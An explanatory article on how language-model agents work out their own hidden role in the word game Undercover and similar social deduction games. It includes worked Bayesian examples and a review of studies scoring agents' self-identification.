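# How language-model agents misjudge their own hidden role

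## Games in which a player does not know its own role

Undercover, also called Who Is the Spy, is a word game for a small group in which nobody knows at the start which side they are on. In a four-player game, for example, three players might receive the word "milk" and the fourth "soy milk". Each player sees only their own word, so nobody can tell yet whether theirs is the common word or the different one. The players then take turns describing their words without saying them. From these descriptions, each player has to work out who holds the different word, and whether they hold it themselves.

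This is a social deduction game, in which players hold secret roles and try to work out one another's from talk and votes. *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) traces it to the Chinese television show Happy Camp in 2012 and uses it to test language-model agents. In such an agent, a large language model (a system trained to continue text) reads the rules and the conversation so far and writes the next move. The agent can misjudge its own role. It may begin by assuming that it holds the common word, which is a sensible first guess, and keep assuming so after the others' clues have made that unlikely.

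### The rules of Undercover

The players who share the majority word are the civilians, and the player with a different but related word is the undercover. Some studies use "villager" or "citizen" instead of "civilian", and "spy" or "impostor" instead of "undercover".

Yanstar Studio's *Undercover for Beginners*, a guide from the maker of an Undercover app, divides each round into three phases. Each player gives a word or phrase describing their own word, the group debates who looks out of place, and everyone still in the game votes to remove one player. Rounds repeat until one side wins. Civilians win by removing every impostor, and impostors win by surviving until only one civilian remains.

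The app also has a character named Mr. White, who receives no word and must improvise. Unlike the other players, Mr. White knows his role from the start, because his card is empty. The others each hold a word, but nothing about it shows whether it is the odd one. In the rules of *CoMet* (2025), a study of metaphor and covert communication in such games, the civilian word is whichever word more players hold, so "soy milk" could be the civilian word in the next game.

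Researchers vary the number of players and how the game ends. In *GIFT*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train models on a very short version with two rounds of clues and a single vote. In *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?*, Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026) introduce the CK-Arena benchmark, which uses six agents, two of them undercover. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) also uses six agents, but only one is undercover, and it adds a rule for deadlocked votes.

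| Version | Civilians | Undercover players | The undercover side wins when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yanstar Studio | varies (3 to 20 players in all) | varies | only one civilian is left |
| Lyu and colleagues | 3 | 1 | the vote removes a civilian |
| Xu and colleagues (CK-Arena) | 4 | 2 | the two sides are equal in number |
| *Inferring Latent Intentions* | 5 | 1 | the undercover reaches the last two players, or three votes in a row end in a tie |

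Before anyone has spoken, a player's chance of being a civilian depends only on how many players have each role. It is three in four in the four-player game, two in three in CK-Arena and five in six in the last version.

The rules on what a player may say matter as much. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, a description may not contradict the speaker's word or repeat an earlier clue, and *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* also forbids players to stray from their keyword. Clues are evidence because they can be vague but not false. If somebody says "it comes from a cow", the holder of "soy milk" can trust that the speaker's word names something that comes from a cow.

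The word pairs are deliberately similar. *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (2025) accepts a pair only if the similarity of its words exceeds a threshold, and the pairs in *Inferring Latent Intentions* include Earl Grey tea with Ceylon tea and ethics with morality. Many early clues therefore fit both words, and a player may learn almost nothing about its own role from a whole round.

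### Why the goal depends on the role

A civilian should try to expose the undercover player, who should try to blend in. As Lyu and colleagues explain, a civilian has to describe the shared word clearly enough for other civilians to recognise an ally, but not so clearly that the undercover player can guess the word and adapt. The undercover player needs clues that are plausible and vague enough to pass as a civilian's. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the undercover player has the word "basketball" while the civilians describe football. The undercover player can safely say that two teams play the sport, because that is true of both.

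A player has to choose between these two plans before anyone has confirmed which one applies. Yanstar Studio therefore lists working out one's own identity as part of the goal for both civilians and undercover players.

Suppose the undercover player, who holds "soy milk", thinks it is a civilian. It will try to help its supposed allies with an exact clue, perhaps "made from beans", and the other three will vote it out. Its votes do less harm than its clues, because when there is only one undercover player, everyone it can accuse is a civilian, and any accusation helps its own side. With two undercover players, it could also vote out its partner. A civilian who wrongly believes it is undercover will give vague clues and so look suspicious to the other civilians.

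*Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* describes a game in which each of four agents privately judges who the spy is after the first round of descriptions. In one configuration, an agent that names itself switches in later rounds to separate reasoning instructions written for concealment. These instructions can't help a spy that never identifies itself, because it never receives them.

### Role withheld and role misstated

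A hidden role is a role in a game that at least one player does not know, possibly including the player who holds it. Self-localisation is working out from evidence which role or position in a situation is one's own. Players of Undercover face this task because they are not told their roles. Each player gets a word, a head count and the other players' clues, and nobody makes any claim about which side that player is on.

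The task also arises in games that may tell a player a false role. In Blood on the Clocktower, a social deduction game run by a referee called the Storyteller, a good team hunts a hidden Demon. According to Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Drunk*, the player who is the Drunk draws the card of a Townsfolk, a good character with a special ability, and the Storyteller pretends for the whole game that the player is that character. If that character would wake at night to learn something, the Drunk wakes too, and the Storyteller may give them false information.

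The Drunk can discover their real role only through play, when their information proves wrong or their ability fails. For example, a player who believes they are the Soldier, and therefore safe from the Demon, might die in the night. Even then, the role is hard to infer, because the Poisoner can cause similar failures in a player whose card is genuine. The Storyteller may also give the Drunk a true answer when a false one would reveal too much.

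Blood on the Clocktower Wiki's *Lunatic* describes a deeper deception, because the player is wrong about which side they are on. The Lunatic is a good player who believes they are the Demon. The Storyteller wakes them to choose victims and points out some players as their minions, though these players may not be minions. The Lunatic may begin to doubt their role when the chosen victims survive, when the supposed minions look puzzled or work against them, or when the Lunatic dies and the game continues. Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation (another character may have protected the victim, for example), and the wiki advises players to assume the role is genuine until something does not make sense. A Lunatic who works out their real role has to switch from trying to kill the good team to helping it.

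The displayed role is the role that the player is shown at the start, whether true or false. For a language-model agent, this is the role named in the prompt, the text that gives the model its instructions. The term comes from *SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of social reasoning tests. One of its tasks, Hidden Role Deduction, puts a model in much the same position as the Drunk or the Lunatic. An override case is a test case in which the displayed role is false, so the agent must reject it. Another task in the collection, Find the Spy, uses the word game and withholds the player's role.

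### How this differs from Werewolf and Avalon

In most social deduction games, players know their own role and have to infer the others'. In Werewolf, under the rules in *A Mind Game*, each player looks at their own card and keeps it secret. Two players learn that they are werewolves, and they open their eyes during the first "night" to recognise each other. One villager learns that they are the seer, who may check one other player each night. The remaining villagers know only that they are innocent. Avalon, in which a hidden minority tries to disrupt a larger group, normally works the same way.

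*Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (2023) describes agents that sort information into facts and statements. Facts include the agent's own role, announcements and voting results. Statements are what other players say in discussion, and the agent treats them as potentially true or potentially deceptive depending on a reliability score from 1 to 10 that it assigns to the speaker. The model then deduces the other players' hidden roles. This design suits Werewolf, where players know their own roles. In a game with a Drunk, an agent with that role would record the wrong role as a fact, and no later observation could correct it.

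The Avalon studies also focus on how agents judge other players' roles. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) use a separate probabilistic model to track beliefs and a language model to converse. Their agent won 67% of its games in a controlled study against human players. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) has models read public transcripts and predict every player's team. Good results in these studies show that an agent can infer other players' roles, but this skill may not carry over to inferring its own.

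One reason is that a player who knows its own role can reason from that knowledge. A villager in Werewolf knows it is not a werewolf and can weigh every accusation against that fact. The player holding "soy milk" does not know whether it is the odd one out, so when another player's clue does not fit its word, it cannot tell from that mismatch alone which of them is.

*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025) includes a playing policy, written by a GPT model, in which a player infers its role by counting the other players whose clues don't match its word. If there is more than one, the player concludes that it is the undercover; if there is only one, it can't tell yet. The rule is sound when there is one undercover and the clues are unambiguous, but clues are often ambiguous, and a careful player would weigh probabilities instead. The rule fails in CK-Arena, where every civilian faces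 two players with the other word and would wrongly conclude that it was the undercover.

A player who changes its mind about its own role may have to abandon its plan and reinterpret the clues it has already given, whereas a player who changes its mind about someone else's role only changes its vote.

### Two ways of getting one's own role wrong

The first candidate error is default-role bias, in which an agent keeps assuming its default role after the evidence has come to favour another. The default role is the one an agent assumes before it has any evidence, usually the majority role. Starting with this assumption is reasonable. In the game with milk and soy milk, an agent that assumes it is a civilian is right three times out of four. Like self-localisation, default-role bias is a descriptive label, not an established technical term.

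The other possible error is to think "I am what I was told". The agent believes the role it was shown, however common or rare that role is. This is also a reasonable starting point, as the advice to the Lunatic suggests, and it becomes an error only when contrary evidence doesn't change the agent's belief. Role fixation covers both errors. In each, the agent treats a role as settled fact, whether it assumed the role or the prompt assigned it, and does not revise that belief in light of later evidence.

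Undercover isolates the first error, assuming that one is an ordinary player, because there is no displayed role to believe. Where a game does state a role, the two errors can be hard to tell apart. A Drunk who believes they are a Townsfolk could be trusting the card or assuming that they are an ordinary member of the good team, and would behave the same way in either case. The Lunatic role makes the errors distinguishable because its card says the player is the Demon, the rarest role in the game. A player who trusts the card will insist on being the Demon, while one who assumes they are ordinary will doubt the card from the start and correctly believe they are on the good team, but without a good reason.

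Self-role accuracy is the share of cases in which an agent names its own true role. An agent can score well on it without inferring anything if the displayed role is true in many of the test cases. Xu and colleagues call correct answers in such SocialMaze cases a "trivial echo of the prompt label", and they treat the override cases, in which the displayed role is false, as the more direct measure of whether a model revises its beliefs. Winning games is even weaker evidence, because most players are civilians and an agent that always assumes it is one will usually be right.

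Researchers also divide the models by how much they reason before answering. Short-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o, reason briefly, while long-reasoning models, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained to reason at length first. On the two SocialMaze tasks that demand the deepest reasoning, Xu and colleagues found that the long-reasoning models produced nearly eight times as much text on average. The models they compared are no longer current, but the division still matters because the long-reasoning models did much better at Hidden Role Deduction.

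## How a player should work out its role from other players' clues

Before anyone has spoken in four-player Undercover, a player's best guess is "I am a civilian", which is right three times in four. The player can then use probability to work out how far the clues should shift them from that guess, and in a small game the calculation is short enough to do by hand.

### Bayes' rule with four suspects

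Call the other three players A, B and C. Either the player itself is undercover, or A is, or B is, or C is. Before anyone speaks, each of these hypotheses has a probability of 1/4, known as its prior. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once the clues are in, known as its posterior:

P(I am undercover | clues) = P(clues | I am undercover) × 1/4 ÷ S

P(A is undercover | clues) = P(clues | A is undercover) × 1/4 ÷ S

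The formulas for B and C have the same form, and S is the sum of the four numerators. The likelihood P(clues | I am undercover) is how probable these clues would be if the player were undercover. The four priors are equal, so they cancel, and the result depends only on the likelihoods.

*Improving Cooperation in Language Games with Bayesian Inference and the Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) applies the same rule to a different word game, in which a clue-giver tries to work out which kind of guesser it is playing with. The clue-giver starts by treating each kind as equally likely and updates the probabilities after every turn. It never becomes completely certain, because any kind of guesser could have made any of the guesses. Similarly, a player in Undercover can't become completely certain of its role as long as a civilian can occasionally give an odd clue.

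The probabilities in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a clue fits the player's word badly with probability 0.6 if its speaker holds the other word and 0.1 if its speaker holds the same word. The clue then fits well with probability 0.4 or 0.9, respectively. Suppose also that the clues are independent, so their probabilities multiply.

Suppose only A's clue fits badly. If the player is undercover, all three others hold the other word, and the likelihood is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. If A is undercover, B and C share the player's word, and the likelihood is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486. If B is undercover, A's clue fits badly even though A shares the player's word, and B's clue fits even though B doesn't, so the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036. The likelihood is the same if C is undercover. The four likelihoods total 0.654, so the probability that the player is undercover is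 0.096 ÷ 0.654, or about 0.15.

| Clues that fit badly | Likelihood if the player is undercover | If A is | If B is | If C is | Probability that the player is undercover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064 | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.064 ÷ 1.036 ≈ 0.06 |
| A's | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096 | 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486 | 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.096 ÷ 0.654 ≈ 0.15 |
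| A's and B's | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.004 | 0.144 ÷ 0.256 ≈ 0.56 |
| All three | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 | 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.216 ÷ 0.234 ≈ 0.92 |

If only one other player's clue fits the player's own word badly, the player should become more confident that it is a civilian, because a civilian expects one of the others to sound odd. Its probability of being undercover falls from 0.25 to 0.15. With two bad fits, the player is slightly more likely than not to be undercover, and with three it should be nearly sure that it is.

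### Why several mismatches point back at the player

If the player is undercover, the other three players' clues agree with one another but not with the player's own. If someone else is undercover, two of those clues agree with the player's and one does not.

The player can't tell from A's clue whether A or the player is undercover, because the two hold different words in both cases. The player has to use B's and C's clues. Each of those clues that fits the player's word badly multiplies the odds of "I am undercover" against "A is undercover" by 6 (0.6 ÷ 0.1), and each that fits well multiplies them by about 0.44 (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

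An agent that never lists itself among the suspects can only suspect A, B or C. When all three clues fit badly, it has to blame one player and treat the other two clues as accidents. That explanation has a likelihood of 0.006, compared with 0.216 for the explanation that the agent itself is the odd one out. The agent also has no reason to suspect any one of the three more than the others, so it will vote more or less at random and may invent a justification afterwards. More clues won't correct the mistake, because a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero whatever the evidence.

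The judging step in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* guards against this omission. The agent guesses all four players' words from their descriptions without being told its own word, so it has to judge its own descriptions the same way as everyone else's.

An agent can also consider at first that it might be undercover, then rule this out too soon. Suppose one clue fits badly in the first round and the player correctly puts its chance of being undercover at 0.15. In the second round all three clues fit badly. Multiplying the likelihoods from both rounds gives 0.0207 for the player, 0.0029 for A and 0.0002 each for B and C, so the player's probability of being undercover rises to 0.86. An agent that recorded "I am a civilian" as a fact after the first round would miss this change.

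A player can also learn from comparing the other players' clues with one another, which the simple calculation leaves out. If two clues clash with "soy milk" but both fit "milk", they suggest that the players who gave them share a word. If the clues clash with "soy milk" in unrelated ways, the mismatches look more like accidents. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* reports that both people and the DeepSeek model arrived at a policy of guessing the opposing word, a guess that players can use to refine their view of their own identity.

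### What weakens the evidence

These probabilities depend on the gap between 0.6 and 0.1. If the two words are so close that a clue for the other word fits badly only 0.2 of the time instead of 0.6, three bad fits give 0.008 ÷ 0.014, or about 0.57, instead of 0.92. A clue vague enough to suit both words equally well does not change any of the probabilities.

*Inferring Latent Intentions* tested how word choice affects play. It ran games with word pairs whose cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two words are in the contexts where they occur, ranged from 0.24 to 0.84. For every pair below 0.79, the undercover player never won and the game ended after one round. More similar pairs brought longer games and some undercover wins. These results concern winning, but they also bear on self-localisation. The clues that expose an undercover player to the others are also the ones it could use to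 infer its own role, so it survives longest in the games where that role is hardest to infer.

Similarity scores are only a rough guide to how much clues reveal. Cow's milk and soy milk scored 0.82, higher than Ceylon tea and Earl Grey at 0.79, yet the undercover player never won with the milk pair, plausibly because the two milks obviously come from different sources. *GameEval* (2023) gives lion and tiger as an example pair, and a clue about stripes would distinguish them just as clearly.

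A skilled undercover player also makes the pattern less clear. The concealment instructions in *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* tell an agent to pick a civilian whose description is close to its own word and to offer similar features. If such imitation lowers the chance that an undercover player's clue fits badly from 0.6 to 0.2, and civilians speak as before, a player who hears one badly fitting clue should put its own probability of being undercover at about 0.24, almost unchanged from the prior. The clue is weaker evidence that the listener is a civilian, because a good imitator would probably not have given it.

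Clues that depend on earlier clues carry less information than they seem to. Suppose B and C simply rephrase what A said, whichever word they hold. Then only A's clue counts, and three bad fits give a probability of 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.43. An agent that treated them as three independent clues would get 0.92, which is far too confident.

Repetition is still useful evidence when the rules forbid untrue clues and the repeated detail is specific. *Inferring Latent Intentions* describes a game in which five players held "Earl Grey tea" and the sixth held "Ceylon tea". The first player described a tea named after a British nobleman, and the next four repeated that detail. Nobody holding "Ceylon tea" could truthfully have done so. The sixth player therefore had strong evidence that it was undercover before it spoke, but it described a tea from the island formerly known as Ceylon,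 and the others voted it out. The study had given this type of agent no step for inferring roles, so we can't tell from the game what the agent believed.

### Larger groups

In a six-player game with one undercover player, as in *GameEval*, the prior probability of being undercover falls from 1/4 to 1/6. The player also hears five clues instead of three, and each clue that fits its word is evidence that it is a civilian. With the original illustrative figures, the probability that the player is undercover is 0.19 if two of the five clues fit badly, 0.69 if three do, and 0.96 if four do.

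The counting rule in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, which needs only two mismatches, therefore agrees with the calculation for four players but not for six. The prompt in *Inferring Latent Intentions* uses a majority test instead, which gets the threshold right in both cases. However, under that test an agent is likely the spy unless most descriptions lead to its own word. Vague clues rarely lead to any particular word, so a civilian who followed the prompt closely could wrongly conclude that it was undercover. In the more cautious prompt from *MAgIC* (2023), an agent whose word differs from what the others describe "may be the undercover".

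With more than one undercover player, each hypothesis is a group of suspects. *CSP4SDG* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes a general method for games such as Avalon. It lists every possible assignment of roles, discards those that the known facts rule out and scores the rest. To judge how likely a player is to have a given role, it adds up the scores of the assignments in which the player has that role. The experiments in *CoMet* used two undercover players and three civilians, which makes ten possible undercover pairs. Four of these include the player itself, so its prior probability of being undercover is 2/5, and a player that assumes by default that it is a civilian is right only three times in five.

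Even a civilian in that game should expect two bad fits out of four, one from each undercover player. Adding up the pairs with the same illustrative figures gives the player a 0.42 probability of being undercover after two bad fits, barely above its starting probability, and 0.69 after three.

### When to keep the default, and when to act against it

A player can reasonably keep assuming it is a civilian as long as the posterior favours that role. The first speaker in the first round has heard no clues, so it has only the prior to go on. A player that has heard one odd clue among three, or several clues that would fit either word, should also keep believing it is a civilian, even if that later turns out to be false.

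A player's choice of clue should depend on how harmful each possible mistake is, as well as on its probable role. Suppose that giving an exact clue while undercover is four times as harmful as giving a vague clue while a civilian. A vague clue is then better whenever the probability of being undercover is above 1/5. The first speaker has a 1/4 probability of being undercover, so it should be vague even though it is probably a civilian. If a player hears one clue that fits its own word badly, the probability that it is undercover falls to 0.15, and it can be more exact. The *MAgIC* prompt includes a similar warning against overly specific clues that might expose a player's role. The harm a mistake would do doesn't change the probability of being undercover, so a player that decides it is a civilian because being undercover would be worse is reasoning incorrectly.

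Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what an agent believes about itself. A confident civilian may give a careful clue, and a player in either role may vote against another player. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that language models also often fail to act well on their beliefs. The researchers decoded beliefs from the internal activity of three open models during strategic games, and calculated that acting optimally on those beliefs would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. The decoded beliefs were also mostly more accurate than what the models said when asked. Asking an agent for its role is still more direct than inferring it from play, but the agent may have worked out more than its answer shows.

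### What would count as default-role bias

A player shows default-role bias when it identifies its own role less accurately than the available evidence permits and most of its errors are guesses of the default role. Both conditions are necessary, because even a perfect reasoner sometimes wrongly guesses the default role.

In the four-player example, an ideal player calls itself undercover when two or three clues fit badly. It names its own role correctly in about 82% of games, compared with 75% for an agent that always answers "civilian". It is right in 88% of the games in which it is a civilian, but in only 65% of those in which it is undercover. So if a study found that agents missed the undercover role a third of the time, that figure alone would not show a bias.

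The direction of an agent's errors helps identify their cause. In 100 games, the ideal player wrongly calls itself a civilian about nine times and undercover about nine times. An agent that always answers "civilian" makes 25 errors, all by calling itself a civilian when it is undercover. An agent that is inaccurate in both directions is more likely to be misreading the clues.

Researchers rarely know the true likelihoods in a real game, so they need another way to establish what players can infer from the evidence. For the Find the Spy task in SocialMaze, Xu and colleagues had 15 people check each game and counted it as solvable if at least ten agreed that the descriptions identified the spy. By this standard, 91% of the checked games were solvable. For their other role game, which requires reasoning by elimination about false role labels, they separated cases where a truthful player had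 made a statement about the model's own character from cases where none had. An agent that fails only when there is no such statement may simply lack information.

The correct answer also depends on how the question is worded. In the earlier example of closely related words, the bad-fit probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1. If the clues of A and B fit badly, the player's probability of being undercover is 0.42, while A and B are at 0.24 each. The player should therefore name itself if asked who is most likely to be undercover, but answer "probably not" if asked whether it is undercover. Only the first question would reveal an agent that doesn't consider itself a suspect.

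Nor can a study assume that language models generally cling to what they believed first. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with the theorem, and several results point to the opposite error:

- In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a model with a strong prior about a scientific hypothesis dropped to 0.51 once it saw new evidence, where combining the two properly gave 0.74.
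- In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model that could not see its own earlier answer gave contrary advice more weight than an ideal Bayesian observer would.
- *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found overreaction to new data.

Sobotka and colleagues, by contrast, report that models in repeated games under-react as play goes on.

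Two measures from the biochemical study could be applied to hidden roles. One compares how much an agent's beliefs move with how much uncertainty they resolve, and the other checks whether its starting belief predicts the direction of later changes. A rational agent scores zero on both, but so would an agent that never changed its mind. Detecting complete role fixation therefore requires comparing the agent's answers with its true role in games where the clues were good enough to reveal it.

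## What agents concluded about themselves in played games

Researchers have run tens of thousands of games of Undercover between language-model agents, but they have rarely checked what the agents thought their own roles were. Only one of the five studies compared below scores this, and its score also includes answers from an easier game. The rest of the evidence is brief remarks and single examples, but it includes both undercover players who took themselves for civilians and civilians who took themselves for undercover players.

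The oldest study is *MAgIC* (2023). *LLMARENA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) included Undercover among seven games for testing agents. The other studies are *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*, Xu and colleagues' CK-Arena benchmark, and *Who's the Impostor?*, in which Fu ran a four-player version, the Impostor Game, 90,720 times.

| Study | Players | Models | Role withheld? | Asks agents about their own role? | Scores the answers? |
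|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MAgIC* | 3, one undercover | 8 models, against GPT-4 | Yes | Yes, directly | Yes, mixed with another game |
| Chen and colleagues | 5, one undercover | 14 models, each against four copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo | Yes | No | No |
| *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* | 4, one undercover | GLM4-9b-Flash in every seat | Apparently | Indirectly, through guesses at every player's word | No |
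| Xu and colleagues (CK-Arena) | 6, two undercover | 18 on the main leaderboard, including GPT-5 | Yes | Yes, in a written analysis | No |
| Fu | 4, one undercover | 9 models | Probably, except in a "team-aware" mode | None reported | None reported |

### MAgIC's self-awareness score

In *MAgIC*, the tested model plays each side of a three-player game against GPT-4, with two rounds of clues. A prompt asks the agent, "Do you think you are the undercover?" The study combines the answers with those from a related game, Chameleon, in a measure it calls self-awareness:

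Self-awareness = 0.6 × (correct role identifications in Chameleon ÷ all role identifications in Chameleon) + (correct role identifications in Undercover ÷ all role identifications in Undercover)

In Chameleon, every player receives the same secret word except the chameleon, who receives none and so knows its role from the start, like Mr. White. The study gives Chameleon the lower weight because players can identify their role much more easily in that game.

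These scores come from agents playing without the study's belief-graph method. The deception score mainly reflects how often a model won as the undercover player or the chameleon, and the win rate covers all five games.

| Model | Self-awareness | Deception | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 73.0 | 65.0 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 55.0 | 65.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 | 55.0 | 75.0 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 53.2 | 40.0 | 26.5 |
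| Claude 2 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 34.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 41.1 | 32.5 | 33.3 |
| Cohere | 35.6 | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 25.9 | 77.5 | 39.3 |

It is hard to tell from these scores how often a model was right in Undercover. The formula can reach 1.6, but the published scores look like percentages, and it is unclear whether the study divided the total by 1.6. If the study did not divide, o1 could have scored 73.0 with perfect answers in Chameleon and only 13% correct in Undercover, but if it did, o1 could have been right every time in Undercover.

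GPT-3.5-turbo's score is more informative because it is so low. On either reading, the model named its role correctly in at most 41% of cases in Undercover. Each model played both sides, and at least half of its seats were civilian ones, so an agent that always answered "civilian" would have scored higher. If the study questioned agents in both roles, GPT-3.5-turbo must sometimes have called itself undercover when it was a civilian, or failed to give a usable answer, so default-role bias alone can't explain its score.

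Roles were also hard to infer in these games. Civilians tended to win at Undercover, so the researchers ran 200 simulations to find 20 word settings with more even results. This probably favoured closely related words, which make the task harder. A three-player game also provides little evidence. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, an ideal undercover player would recognise its role after one round in only 36% of games, because both of the other clues would have to fit badly. A second round would help, but nobody has worked out the best possible score in these games, so a model that scored 55 may have reasoned badly or done nearly as well as the clues allowed.

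### The claim that only GPT-4 identified itself

Chen and colleagues report that, of the seven models they compared in this part of the study, only GPT-4 could identify itself as the undercover player. Each model played 100 games in that role, with at most two rounds per game.

The claim rests on what the researchers call manual analysis. They read 50 games per model to check whether the model's clues described its word accurately. They print one example of self-identification, but don't say how many games they read for signs of it, or in how many of those GPT-4 recognised its role.

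In that example, the other four players describe a desert animal that has humps, is common in the Middle East and carries people or goods. GPT-4 replies that its own word is "Kangaroo" and the others seem to have a word related to camels, so it is probably undercover. It then considers how to blend in and votes for another player. However, the printed prompt doesn't match this reply. It addresses player 2 and gives the word "Camel", although the study describes GPT-4 as player 4 with the word "Kangaroo". The researchers may have printed another player's prompt above GPT-4's answer.

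The example is also easy. Kangaroos can live in deserts, so one of the four clues might fit, but the other three clearly don't. With the same illustrative probabilities, the player would have a 0.84 chance of being undercover. GPT-4 recognised its role here, but this doesn't show that it could do so if the two words were closer in meaning.

The researchers also asked agents to guess the other players' words before voting. GPT-4 guessed at least one correctly in 80% of games, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so in 86%. But GPT-4 guessed all of them correctly in 20% of games, compared with 10% for the next best model, Qwen-72B-Chat, and 6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

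If the tested model was undercover as usual when it made these guesses, guessing every word correctly meant seeing that all the other players shared a word it did not have. It then only had to conclude that it was undercover. An agent that guessed only one player's word correctly could still think the other player was the odd one out. These figures support the claim that GPT-4 was better placed than the other models to work out its role, but they don't show how often any model did so. A player can also recognise that it is undercover without guessing the civilians' exact word.

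### Agents that changed their minds in the wrong direction

In *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*, the small model GLM4-9b-Flash played all four seats in 100 games per prompt version. According to the study's outline of the game, a model should know its assigned role. This conflicts with the rest of the study, where agents must decide whether they are the spy and the basic prompts give them only a player number and a word.

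After each round, a program uses an agent's guesses at the four words to work out which player the agent considers the spy. The researchers report that spies often judged themselves non-spies in later rounds, and that civilians sometimes judged themselves spies. They give no counts for either error.

Even a small model could get its role right. In one game, one player had the word "cantaloupe" and the others had "watermelon". After the first round, the player with "cantaloupe" concluded that it was the spy. It then described a sweet, juicy fruit with mainly green skin, and it won.

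In another game, the spy had "car" and the civilians had "plane". The spy had concluded that it was the spy and was following the concealment instructions. In the second round, it described a form of transport with seats that can carry several people. But it later judged that it was not the spy. The study also reports that a civilian, Player 3, then judged that "he" was the spy, but it is unclear whether "he" means Player 3 or the real spy.

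The player with "car" first identified its role correctly, then changed its mind and concluded that it had the default role, so default-role bias does not explain its mistake.

One likely reason agents misjudge their own role is that the researchers leave an agent's own word out of the judging prompt to reduce bias. If the spy gives a clue that fits both planes and cars, neither the spy nor the other players can tell from that clue who the spy is. If the spy could see its word, "car", while judging, it could still notice that the other players' clues don't match it.

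Mistakes about one's own role also make the study's other results harder to interpret. When the researchers added the concealment instructions to their most successful prompts, civilian wins fell from 81 to 75 in 100 games, and the share of wrong civilian votes rose from 16.7% to 25%. Better disguises may account for some of this. But a civilian who thinks it is the spy also receives the concealment instructions, and the voting rules then make it vote for another player at random, which will be wrong two times in three. The six-game difference in wins could also be due to chance.

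### Games that recorded beliefs without scoring them

Xu and colleagues collected much of the information needed to measure self-localisation. They prompt agents in CK-Arena to determine their own identity, and each agent writes an analysis of it alongside every clue and vote. However, they don't score these analyses. They measure wins, survival and clue quality, and their overall rating gives 75% of the weight to winning, 15% to survival and 10% to voting accuracy.

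The game logs can include the agents' full reasoning. If the researchers kept it, they could compare each agent's reasoning with its true role. The comparison would also cover newer models than the older studies did, because the leaderboard includes GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone scoring the reasoning would have to allow for the prompt, where agents read that there are one or two undercover players, although there are always two. An agent could therefore reasonably start with any probability of being undercover from 1/6 to 1/3.

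Fu reports impostor win rates from 27.8% to 69.0% in the Impostor Game. The study's abstract lists measures of votes, detection accuracy, outcomes and the shape of the voting network, but none of whether agents identified their own role. The effect of speaking order may offer some indirect evidence. Fu found that speaking in the middle or late reduced the impostor's chances by 1.11 percentage points, even though an impostor that speaks late has heard more clues and should be better able to recognise its role and adapt. Impostors may have made little use of the extra clues, or they may have recognised their role but had few safe descriptions left to give.

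Two studies from 2026 elicited agents' beliefs during play but do not report scores for how well agents identified their own roles. In *Inferring Latent Intentions*, some agents form a hypothesis about their own role before they describe their word, but the results concern spy win rates and game length. Mirakhor (2026) asked agents for their beliefs at fixed points in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, a social deduction game, using models from 21 families. The beliefs were well calibrated, meaning the agents' confidence broadly matched how often they were right. Impostors in Among Us normally know they are impostors, so the uncertainty is about other players. Researchers could use the same method in Undercover by also asking agents about their own role.

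### Whether the prompts encourage the mistake

In the voting stage, Chen and colleagues ask agents which of "the other players (excluding yourself)" is undercover. An agent could easily take this to mean that it is not undercover itself. The tested model was the only undercover player in all 100 of its games, so the question never had a correct answer for it.

The researchers probably just wanted to stop agents voting for themselves. They could have done so by asking which other player the agent wanted to remove. That question would not imply anything about the agent's own role.

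Other studies word the question differently. In the basic voting prompt of *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games*, the agent has to give the suspected spy's number, from 1 to 4, and can choose its own. The *MAgIC* prompt might have the opposite effect to the prompt in Chen and colleagues' study. It includes a hint that a mismatch may mean the agent is undercover, but in a three-player game every civilian faces one player with a different word. A civilian that took the hint too readily would call itself undercover, which could help explain GPT-3.5-turbo's low score.

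None of these studies varied only this wording, so its effect is unknown. The phrase "excluding yourself" doesn't always prevent self-identification, since it also appears in the prompt printed with GPT-4's kangaroo answer.

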